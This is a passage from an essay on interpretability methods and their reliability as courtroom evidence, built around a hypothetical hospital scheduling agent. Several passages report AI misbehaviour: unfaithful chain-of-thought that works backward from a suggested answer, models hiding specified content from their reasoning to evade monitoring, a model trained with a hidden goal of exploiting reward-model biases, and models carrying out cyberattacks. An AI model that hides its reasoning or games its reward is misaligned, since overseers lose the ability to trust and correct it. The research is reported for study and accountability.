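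Unlike a probe, which can only detect something the analyst has already named, a sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody had in mind. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few items from a dictionary of many thousands, and then to rebuild the original list from those few. Researchers call the items latents or features, and work out what each one represents by reading the passages of text that activate it most strongly.

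In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used both tools on hospital discharge summaries. They took two versions of the language model Gemma 2 and ready-made autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each. They recorded each latent's strongest activation in each summary and trained a probe to predict from those values whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, so the probe could seldom rely on an explicit mention.

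In both models, the latent that best predicted race responded to references to African-American identity. Given one Black and one white patient picked at random, this latent would be more active on the Black patient's summary 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger, compared with 50% by chance. It also responded to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. More troublingly, it responded to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

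The labels on the latents had to be revised to make sense in a hospital. A public database labelled one as relating to vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in the discharge summaries it responded to heart valve replacement. Another, labelled as stock management, concerned the administration of patient care, including scheduling. An expert who relied on labels drawn from general text could badly mislead a court about a medical product.

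These tools can help show what a developer could have discovered before release. An engineer could list the latents that were active when the scheduling agent ranked patients, and might notice one for unreliable people among the expected ones for heart disease and surgical risk. The engineer would not need to suspect beforehand that missed appointments affected the ranking, but would need to run the agent on a file that activated the latent.

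But finding a concept in the activations does not prove that the network used it. The agent's activations could represent a patient's missed appointments without this information affecting its output.

### Changing the network and running it again

Researchers test whether an internal part of a network affects the output by changing that part and running the network again. They can set it to zero (ablation), turn it up or down (steering), or replace its value with one recorded while the network processed a different input (activation patching).

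Ahsan and Wallace gave their two models 500 short accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Turning up the latent for Black identity raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger. Turning up latents for white identity lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. The latent for Black identity therefore influenced the models' judgments rather than only correlating with them.

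Ablation can also test a repair. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients with a history of cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes cut the figure to 64%, and setting the latent to zero cut it to 46%. A claimant could use such a comparison to show that a precaution existed and how much it would have helped. The evidence would have to come from the product's actual task, however, because the repair worked less well when the models had to reason about realistic clinical notes.

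Activation patching locates the part of a network that carries a piece of information. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) describes an experiment in which the language model OLMo invented a patient with multiple sclerosis, at first a 42-year-old woman. The researchers then inserted a pattern of activations associated with "male" at a single point, the last part of the word "sclerosis" in the eighteenth layer, and the model produced a 45-year-old man with a largely unchanged description. The inserted pattern did not switch the gender at its ordinary strength, but at double strength or more it did so in all 1,000 descriptions generated for each condition.

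In the hospital case, the analyst would start with two versions of the patient's file, the real one, which scores 20, and a copy without the missed appointments, which scores 70. The analyst would run the copy through the model and save the activations, then run the real file repeatedly, each time replacing the activations in one part of the model with the saved ones. If replacing them in one part raised the score from 20 to nearly 70, the effect of the missed appointments passed through that part. To show a general tendency, and not just explain one patient's score, the analyst would have to repeat the experiment on many patients and find that the effect passes through the same part.

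*Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) contrasts causal experiments of this kind with Shapley-based explanations, which it calls correlational. That label doesn't quite fit the version in the hospital example, where the analyst changed the file and reran the model. Such an analysis can show that an entry in the file affected the score, but only an internal intervention can show how it did so.

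Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can measure every part of a network exactly, intervene anywhere in it and reproduce results perfectly. Most accident investigations don't allow this. An engineer who examines a broken bolt, for example, cannot repeat the break under different loads. But researchers can reproduce an AI system's failure only if the developer has kept the version of the model involved and the hospital has kept a full record of what the agent received. A developer that silently updates its product every few weeks could unintentionally destroy the best evidence.

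### A diagnosis traced through Claude

The methods described so far examine one part of a network, or one kind of information, at a time. An attribution graph is an attempt to map the whole chain of steps from an input to an output. The best-known examples are in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., March 2025), which traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model answered a range of prompts.

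The researchers first trained a more readable substitute for part of Claude. It contained 30 million features, few of them active at any one time, and many corresponded to concepts that people recognise. The substitute did not reproduce the original perfectly, so they added terms to account for the difference on each prompt. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output, discarded the weak connections, and grouped features with similar meanings by hand. The resulting graph was a hypothesis about Claude, which they tested by suppressing groups of features in the original model.

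In one medical example, researchers gave Claude a description of a 32-year-old woman, thirty weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about, and Claude suggested visual disturbances. That answer is sensible if the patient has pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name.

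In the graph, features for the patient's condition and symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for other signs of the illness, including visual problems and protein in the urine, Claude's two most likely answers. A weaker path went through features for gall bladder and bile duct disorders. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

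A similar graph of the scheduling agent's decision could show whether the missed appointments lowered the patient's priority directly or through another idea, such as a prediction that the patient would not turn up. The graph would be the most detailed evidence available about a single output. To get it, the family would need the agent's parameters, a trained substitute model and an expert who could interpret the result. Lindsey and colleagues stress that even a successful graph captures only a small part of what the model does.

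Researchers can also combine several graphs to explain a recurring kind of mistake. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of features, active by default, that made Claude decline to answer. When a prompt contained a familiar name, other features suppressed this group. This usually worked well, because Claude tended to have some information about people with familiar names. But when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude confidently named one he did not write. The features for familiar names had apparently suppressed the refusal even though Claude lacked the information to answer. When the researchers weakened those features enough, Claude declined to answer.

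This finding concerns a general mechanism, so it is relevant to breach. In his case against OpenAI, Mark Walters failed to name a precaution. A similar explanation for ChatGPT would not have identified one, but his expert would have known from it where to look.

### Tracing a fault to the training data

A developer may have been careless in choosing what to train the model on. Analysts can use training-data attribution to look for the training examples that most affected a given output. In principle, an analyst could remove one old surgical record, retrain the model from scratch and see whether the patient's score changed. Doing this for millions of records would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the result with a statistical technique called the influence function.

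The calculation asks what would happen to an output if one training example had counted for slightly more. The analyst works out the direction in which that example pulls the model's parameters, then allows for how firmly the rest of the training data hold those parameters in place. The last step is to see how the patient's score responds to the resulting shift. In symbols,

influence of example z on the score ≈ −∇s · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z),

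where ∇L(z) describes how the model's error on example z changes with its parameters, H measures how sharply the total training error curves as they change, and ∇s describes how the score depends on them. A negative result means that giving the example more weight would have lowered the patient's priority. For a large network H is far too big to calculate exactly, and analysts use approximations.

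Suppose the records with the most negative influence nearly all came from one clinic, where clerks used to move patients down the list after a missed appointment. The family could then criticise the developer for training on those lists without removing the clerks' adjustments. It might also object that the developer rewarded the agent for reproducing old rankings when it could have asked surgeons to rank cases by clinical urgency. An influence function identifies training examples, but people still have to work out which human choice put them in the data and whether that choice was unreasonable.

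If the influential examples came instead from ordinary web pages, the fault might have been present before this developer started working on the model. Many companies build their products on a general model that another company trained, and the hospital's developer would then have reason to blame its supplier. An analyst could look for evidence of a general tendency by adding up the influence of each source across many patients. All of this requires access to the training data, which the developer may keep secret.

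### The agent's own explanation

The easiest explanation to obtain is the agent's own written explanation. Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The scheduling agent might have written that the patient was stable and could wait until after the urgent cases. Hospital staff could also have asked it afterwards why it ranked the patient so low.

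Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because the model uses its earlier text as input when it generates the rest. An analyst can test for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether the ranking changes. An explanation given in response to a later question cannot have influenced the ranking, and the model may have no access to the computation that produced the ranking.

Neither kind necessarily mentions what influenced the answer. In the experiment on belligerence, the models had to state the patient's race and then explain their answer. None of the explanations mentioned race as a factor, even though the researchers had changed the answers by manipulating a latent for race.

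The agent's account can still be used to prove what staff could have known at the time, whether or not it correctly described the computation. If the agent had written in its log that it was placing the patient lower because of missed appointments, anyone at the hospital who read the log would have had a warning.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative about some models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Investigators may therefore have to look in the activations for more of what they want to know.

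*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which picks out the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. Researchers first measure how small changes in the activations at each layer affect the model's output, and average these measurements over many positions in text. They can then use the average to translate new activations into a list of words. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, October 2026) described an improved version that discards the noisiest measurements and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

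An analyst who applied such a lens to the scheduling agent might find "unreliable" among the words when the agent ranked the patient, even though the log listed only stable symptoms. That would be a good reason to investigate further, but the analyst would have to suppress the concept and rerun the agent to learn whether it affected the ranking.

### Faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computed. They often test this by checking whether the explanation predicts the model's outputs, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this test is not enough. Under their definition, an explanation is faithful over a given range of inputs to the extent that the intermediate steps it describes match the model's activations at each layer.

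One explanation of the scheduling agent is that it subtracts points for each missed appointment. Another is that it uses missed appointments to predict whether patients will turn up, and favours those who probably will. Both explanations might correctly predict the agent's score for every patient in a test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would then call both behaviourally faithful, but at most one can be faithful to the steps inside the model.

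Which explanation is right could determine what counts as a reasonable precaution. Under the first, the developer could have solved the problem by removing missed appointments from the files. Under the second, the agent might also have marked down patients who lived far away or had no telephone number, and removing one entry would have left the danger in place. A different kind of patient would also be at risk, so the harm the developer should have foreseen would differ too.

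An explanation may be faithful over one range of inputs but not another. If an engineer verified it on routine admissions, it may still be wrong for emergency transfers, which is a serious gap if the person who died was an emergency transfer.

### The methods at the end of 2026

Researchers built sparse autoencoders and substitute models because most of them thought individual neurons, which mix unrelated concepts, could not explain a language model. In 2026, several researchers challenged that belief.

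Earlier in the year, Arora and colleagues used their finding about compact descriptions to build a method that traces a chain of computation directly through a model's neurons. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated, from preliminary checks on the open model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata suggests that much of what looked like a random mixture comes from a neuron's original job spreading to related material. For example, one neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis.

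*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a more technical companion study, tested whether such descriptions can be used to make predictions. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron examined in a related model. Given only the description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from a random one with 95% accuracy. A description that supports accurate predictions is much more useful to an expert witness than a label that only sounds right.

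Earlier researchers had mostly labelled neurons by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, instead looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in a Llama model responded both to a question about password-cracking software and to a question about the Gospels. In each case it was adding the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Labelled only by what activates it, this neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture of concepts.

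Changing a fact in a model usually required altering many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In the scheduling agent, the penalty for missed appointments is probably also spread over many parts that an investigator could interpret.

If this work holds up on commercial products, a litigant's expert could examine the actual model, and the other side could no longer object that the explanation describes an imperfect substitute. Developers would also not have to train a substitute or a dictionary, which would reduce the burden of inspecting a model before release.

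Comparing neurons may also help separate one company's contribution to a model from another's. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a model that had received extra training with its counterpart in the original model. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that the extra training had hidden in the model. If the hospital's developer had adapted a supplier's model, the same technique might show whether the reliance on missed appointments came from the adaptation.

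The largest laboratories have become more interested in practical investigations than in complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had made this change and given up its more ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer whole models. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team now spends much of its effort finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, including cyberattacks that the company's models carried out on real systems. Such an investigation often tries to establish which features of the situation drove the model's decision, which the family of the dead patient would also want to know.

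Explaining one decision completely still takes a great deal of work, and larger models take more. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), published after Cammarata's essay, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed at each step to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many at each step, and a scheduling agent takes many steps to rank a list of patients.

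## How far the explanations can be trusted

An analyst who does all that work may still reach the wrong answer, and a wrong explanation can look just as convincing as a right one. In the hospital case, the family cannot prove a fault with a method that often produces false reports of faults, and the developer cannot show much care by pointing to an inspection that would have missed the problem. Researchers have learned a good deal about these failures, partly by testing the methods on networks they had deliberately scrambled or that were small enough to search completely.

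### Explanations that ignore what the model learned

Some early methods produced explanations that depended very little on what the network had learned. A saliency map shades the parts of an image that apparently mattered most to a network's answer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several ways of drawing these maps. They replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map after each step. A map that reflected what the network had learned should have changed a lot. The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same even after all the learned parameters had been replaced. Plain gradient maps, which measure how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the output, passed the test.

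In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, so that there was no real relationship to learn, and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the pictures. The paper compares the methods that failed to an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training. In the paper's medical example, if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanation did not change, the explanation would give doctors no information about how scans relate to diagnoses.

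Looking at the maps was a poor way to catch the problem. In maps made with integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several of the model's layers. But the positive and negative signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, were no longer related to the original ones. A juror who saw the two maps side by side might well have thought they matched.

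Explanations of classifiers trained on medical data can have the same weakness. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues trained a classifier to 96% accuracy on a standard breast cancer dataset, then trained the same classifier on random labels. They found the Shapley explanations of the two versions hard to tell apart.

The 2018 results look less final in light of later work. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that whether a method passes depends on the task. The researchers made images that each contained two objects and trained a network to classify only one of them. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from its maps for a random network. An expert therefore cannot accept or reject a method for every purpose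 based on one check.

Newer tools can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that attribution methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time identified brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. In the hospital case, an expert could repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the scheduling agent. If it also found a latent for unreliable people there, finding one in the real agent would prove very little.

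### Disagreement between methods

Two methods can both respond to what a model has learned and still explain the same decision differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Almost all usually ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. They worried when the methods disagreed about which factors mattered most, how the factors ranked, or whether a factor had counted for or against the outcome. They did not expect the raw numbers to match, since the methods use different scales.

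The researchers then measured how much six methods disagreed on four datasets. One dataset described criminal defendants by seven facts, such as age and number of earlier offences. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes disagreed so much that one method tended to rank facts lower when the other ranked them higher. Agreement was worse on news articles. When the researchers compared the 11 words that each method ranked as most important, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. On images, two widely used methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, agreed closely, with a correlation of about 0.90 between their rankings, but the correlation between the rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

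Disagreement seemed to grow with the number of factors and the complexity of the model, which is a problem for anyone explaining an agent that reads long patient files. The people who used these methods also had no good way to settle it. Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

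Some of this conflict is less serious than it looks, because the methods answer different questions. In the earlier calculation for the dead patient, the missed appointments had a Shapley value of −40, but deleting them from the real file raised the score by 50. Both figures are correct, but if one expert gave the jury the first and another gave the second, the jury might conclude that one of them had made a mistake.

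Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that they are right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how developers can control how much the methods disagree by training a model so that different methods explain it in the same way. If a developer had done this, agreement between two methods would be much weaker evidence that either was right.

### What attribution scores cannot settle

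Even a correctly calculated attribution score may fail to show how the model would respond to a change in the patient's file. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties that their designers considered strengths. A method is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate effects, each factor gets the score it would have got on its own. A method is complete if the scores for all the factors add up to the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output for a reference group:

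Σ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the reference group.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, the most popular way of calculating Shapley values, have both properties.

Imagine two models that set a priority score using only the number of missed appointments, and a reference group with equal numbers of patients in each row of this table.

| Missed appointments | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
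| 0 | 90 | 60 |
| 1 | 75 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 45 | 60 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 |

Models A and B both have an average score of 60. A patient who missed two appointments also scores 60 under both, so each model's attribution to missed appointments is 60 − 60 = 0. But model A subtracts 15 points for each missed appointment, while model B ignores them. An expert who saw only the zero attribution could not tell which model had scored the patient.

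Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen with any class of models as flexible as neural networks. Suppose an expert uses attribution scores to decide whether a model depends on some factor. The test's sensitivity is the share of dependent models it is certain to catch, and its specificity is the share of independent models it is certain to clear. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

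If the test is guaranteed to catch 80% of the models that depend on the factor, it can be guaranteed to clear no more than 20% of the models that don't. Someone who never looked at the model would do just as well by guessing at random and saying 80% of the time that it depends on the factor.

This is a worst-case result, and the scores might work better on real networks. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five made up of tables of records and three of images. They used the scores to predict whether increasing a factor would raise the output, and whether the factor affected the output at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

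The paper also offers a reply to its own theorem, which is to change the input and run the model again. If a proportion q of the possible small changes would reveal that the model depends on a factor, then n random trials will find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If an effect appears in 1% of trials, about 300 trials give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a harder example with ten factors, researchers calculated that roughly 20,000 runs would catch more than 90% of the models that responded to a small change, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how abruptly the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows very quickly as factors are added. A company selling a scheduling agent to hospitals could probably afford 20,000 runs. For a question such as whether missed appointments lower a patient's priority, such behavioural testing is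 more reliable than an attribution score.

An explanation may also be unreliable if the model has since been retrained. Patients who miss appointments may also tend to live far from the hospital, so one model could rely on missed appointments and an equally accurate one on distance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such correlated factors can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking that is faithful to each model must put missed appointments first for one and distance first for the other, so it is not stable. A ranking that stays the same is either wrong about one of the models or incomplete because it leaves the two factors unranked. If the hospital's developer has kept only a retrained version of its agent, an accurate explanation of that version may be false of the one that ranked the patient.

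### Several circuits for one behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability avoids some of these problems because researchers can intervene inside the network. But more than one explanation of the mechanism may pass their tests. Researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that can reproduce a behaviour by itself. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a behaviour has only one such circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

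They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each had about 536 interpretations as a series of logical steps, all consistent with the neurons' activations. The researchers also took two different procedures for computing "exclusive or" and searched the network for each. They found both, in 159 different mappings between procedure and neurons. All 159 passed a standard causal test perfectly, meaning that altering the relevant neurons changed the output exactly as expected under that procedure.

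When the researchers enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The researchers acknowledge that language models are drastically different from these toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why. A larger network that they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

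How much this matters in court depends on what the experts disagree about. Suppose they find two different circuits in the scheduling agent, both leading from the missed appointments to the low score. They still agree that the missed appointments lowered the score, which is what matters for causation. Their disagreement is more serious for breach, because the right precaution can depend on the mechanism. Relatedly, Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation need not be unique if people want it only to predict or control the model.

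The analyst's choices also affect the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that a circuit depends on both the model and the procedure used to find it. The analyst chooses a sample of inputs and decides how important a part must be to stay in the circuit. A small change in the measurements can produce a very different circuit, and the paper adds that researchers seldom report how stable their circuits are.

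Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separated this instability into several kinds. A circuit may change when the analyst uses a new batch of similar examples, a problem their improved method substantially reduces. It may also change when someone rewords the prompts, and they think the model really does use different circuits for different wordings. They doubt anyone can find one circuit that explains a task people can phrase in countless ways. A third kind, large differences in how well a circuit appears to fit individual examples, is mostly harmless and comes from how researchers calculate the error.

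The effect of wording would matter for a scheduling agent because doctors word their referral letters differently. A developer that had tested the agent's inner workings on neatly completed forms might have learned little about how it handled a hurried letter. An expert who used invented letters to find a circuit would also need to check that the dead patient's actual referral letter activated it.

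### How much an analysis leaves out

A method can be accurate when it works and still fail most of the time. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples, including the pre-eclampsia diagnosis, are successes, and they call them a biased sample. Choosing successes is a reasonable way to show what a new tool can do, but the family's expert has to explain one particular decision, and the method may not produce a clear graph for it.

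The figure comes from one technique applied to a model released in 2024, and the neuron-based methods of 2026 may raise it. For now, an expert who presents a clear graph should disclose how many attempts produced nothing useful. If an expert made forty graphs from slightly different versions of the file and kept only the one that featured missed appointments, a court would want to know about the other thirty-nine.

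Gaps in coverage also weaken a finding that nothing was wrong. In one example, Lindsey and colleagues saw no sign that Claude was doing a real calculation, but they could not rule out one that their method had missed. The hospital's developer would face the same limit if it produced a graph that did not include missed appointments. The agent might have ignored them, or their effect might have passed through parts of the network that the method does not trace.

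### When the model explains itself

A model's written reasoning is the easiest explanation for a jury to follow, but it can be false. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem involving the cosine of 23,423 and told it that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote out working that gave the cosine as 0.8. The attribution graph indicated that Claude had reached this figure by dividing the suggested answer by 5, because the next step in the problem was to multiply by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, Claude's working consistently led to those answers instead.

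In earlier work, researchers had planted a hint and had a good idea of what they would find. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, without planting anything. One warning sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and defends it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to think at length before answering were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

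A model's reasoning is also more faithful in some situations than in others. In earlier experiments, researchers cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that the results depended on the combination of model, task and type of reasoning. A developer's evidence that its agent reasons faithfully about drug doses would therefore be weak evidence that it does so when ranking patients. The paper also separates faithfulness from monitorability, or how easily an observer can detect a problem. A model's stated reasons may all be genuine and still leave out an important one.

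In 2025 many researchers thought such reasoning was flawed but worth reading. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers invest in monitoring it alongside other safety methods, but warned that the ability to do so might be fragile. Later evidence supports the warning. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

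One of those properties is a model's need to write out difficult reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models in the tests could manage only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

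Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. In the hospital case, such an agent would most immediately affect the evidence of what people knew. Even staff who read its log carefully would have less warning of its faults, so the family would find it harder to show that staff had ignored a warning.

### Explanations from people with an interest

Most of these studies come from researchers who wanted to know whether a method worked. Bordt and colleagues consider what happens when the person giving the explanation prefers a particular answer. They distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the most accurate explanation, from adversarial ones, where the parties' interests conflict. A developer and a hospital debugging a scheduling agent together are in a cooperative setting. If a patient dies, the two organisations may each want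 an explanation that blames the other, and the family may want one that blames both.

An interested party can choose among many explanations of the same decision. When Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one person's result in a dataset about income, the explanations differed markedly. One method gave a lot of weight to the first of twelve factors, while another gave the most to the ninth. The party can also choose a method's settings and the reference group it uses for comparison. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the decision, offer even more choice. In a dataset of loan applicants with twenty factors each, the researchers found more than a hundred such explanations for every applicant.

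A developer can also choose which model to sell. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. A company could pick the model whose explanations looked more respectable and lose very little accuracy. None of this requires dishonesty or even a conscious decision, but other researchers have shown that a model's owner can also manipulate its explanations on purpose.

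Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind are unsuitable for adversarial settings. An outside examiner can rule out absurd methods, but when two reasonable methods conflict, there is no true explanation to check them against. An interested party can still prove some things about a model, and the conclusion would go too far if it were meant to rule that out. For example, a test can show whether deleting one of twenty entries in a file raises a low score, even though there may be no single correct way to divide that score among the entries. Bordt and colleagues suggest that examiners would often do better to test a system's decisions directly.

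A lawsuit also differs from a loan refusal, where the applicant gets one explanation from the bank and usually has no way to check it. The family can hire its own expert and ask the court to order access to the agent. That helps, but the family's expert also has an interest in the outcome, and could run six methods and report only the one that pointed to the missed appointments. Both experts would be more believable if they committed to their methods and settings before seeing any results, and then disclosed every analysis they ran.

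### Checking an explanation

The best reason to trust interpretability is that experts can test many of its claims. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, named and grouped Claude's features before measuring the effects of suppressing them, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. They also warn that some of these tests succeed automatically, because their technique holds part of the network at chosen values, and effects within that part are bound to match their graph of the model's computation. They therefore give the most weight to changes in what the model writes.

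A successful intervention still leaves some doubt, since Méloux and colleagues found many conflicting explanations that passed their tests perfectly. Combining methods can reduce that doubt if the methods are likely to fail for different reasons. SHAP and integrated gradients share the weakness that Bilodeau and colleagues identified, so agreement between them is little extra evidence. The family would have a much better case if deleting the missed appointments raised the patient's score, suppressing a latent for unreliable people raised it by a similar amount, and neither change had that effect in an untrained copy of the agent.

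Researchers can also plant a fault in a model, so that they know in advance what a correct explanation should find. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of those biases was giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When Lindsey's team suppressed the features related to the biases, the probability that the model would start such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

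Researchers can measure how often a method misses a real problem and how often it reports a false one if they test it on enough planted faults and enough models that have none. Some American courts consider such error rates when they decide whether to admit expert evidence. Even a good method can produce mostly false alarms when real faults are rare. For example, if a method catches 90% of real faults and wrongly flags 10% of harmless influences, a developer might use it to examine 1,000 possible influences on its agent, of which 10 are real faults. The method will flag 9 of the real faults and 99 harmless influences, so only about one warning in twelve will be correct.

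The developer could separate real faults from false alarms by editing patient files and rerunning the agent, but that work counts toward the burden of precautions in the Hand formula. After the death, an expert who had a separate reason to suspect missed appointments, such as a remark in the agent's log, could put more trust in a positive result. An expert who settled on missed appointments after searching a thousand influences would face the same risk of false alarms as the developer. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, in which case error rates measured on planted faults would be too low.

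| Method | Main failure | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Some barely depend on what the network learned | Redraw the map after randomising the network's parameters or training labels |
| Shapley values and integrated gradients | The score may not show how the model responds to a change, and versions disagree | Change the entry in the file and rerun the model |
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | They can find plausible concepts in an untrained network | Repeat the analysis on an untrained copy, then suppress the concept in the real model |
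| Circuits | Several may fit equally well, and results vary with the examples, wording and settings | Repeat with new examples and wordings, and report how much the circuit changes |
| Attribution graphs | Many prompts yield no satisfying explanation, and graphs omit part of the computation | Suppress features in the original model, and disclose failed attempts |
| The model's written reasoning | It may leave out or misstate what influenced the answer | Alter the suspected influence and see whether the answer changes when the stated reasons do not |

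## When a fault that could have been found counts as foreseeable

Suppose an expert shows, with methods that pass these checks, that the scheduling agent marked patients down for missed appointments. The developer may answer that it did not know. The family would reply that it should have known, and could set out the argument like this:

1. A court charges a developer with whatever a reasonable inquiry would have revealed.
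2. A reasonable inquiry into a model now includes looking inside it.
3. Looking inside this model before the patient died would have revealed its reliance on missed appointments.
4. The harm was therefore foreseeable.

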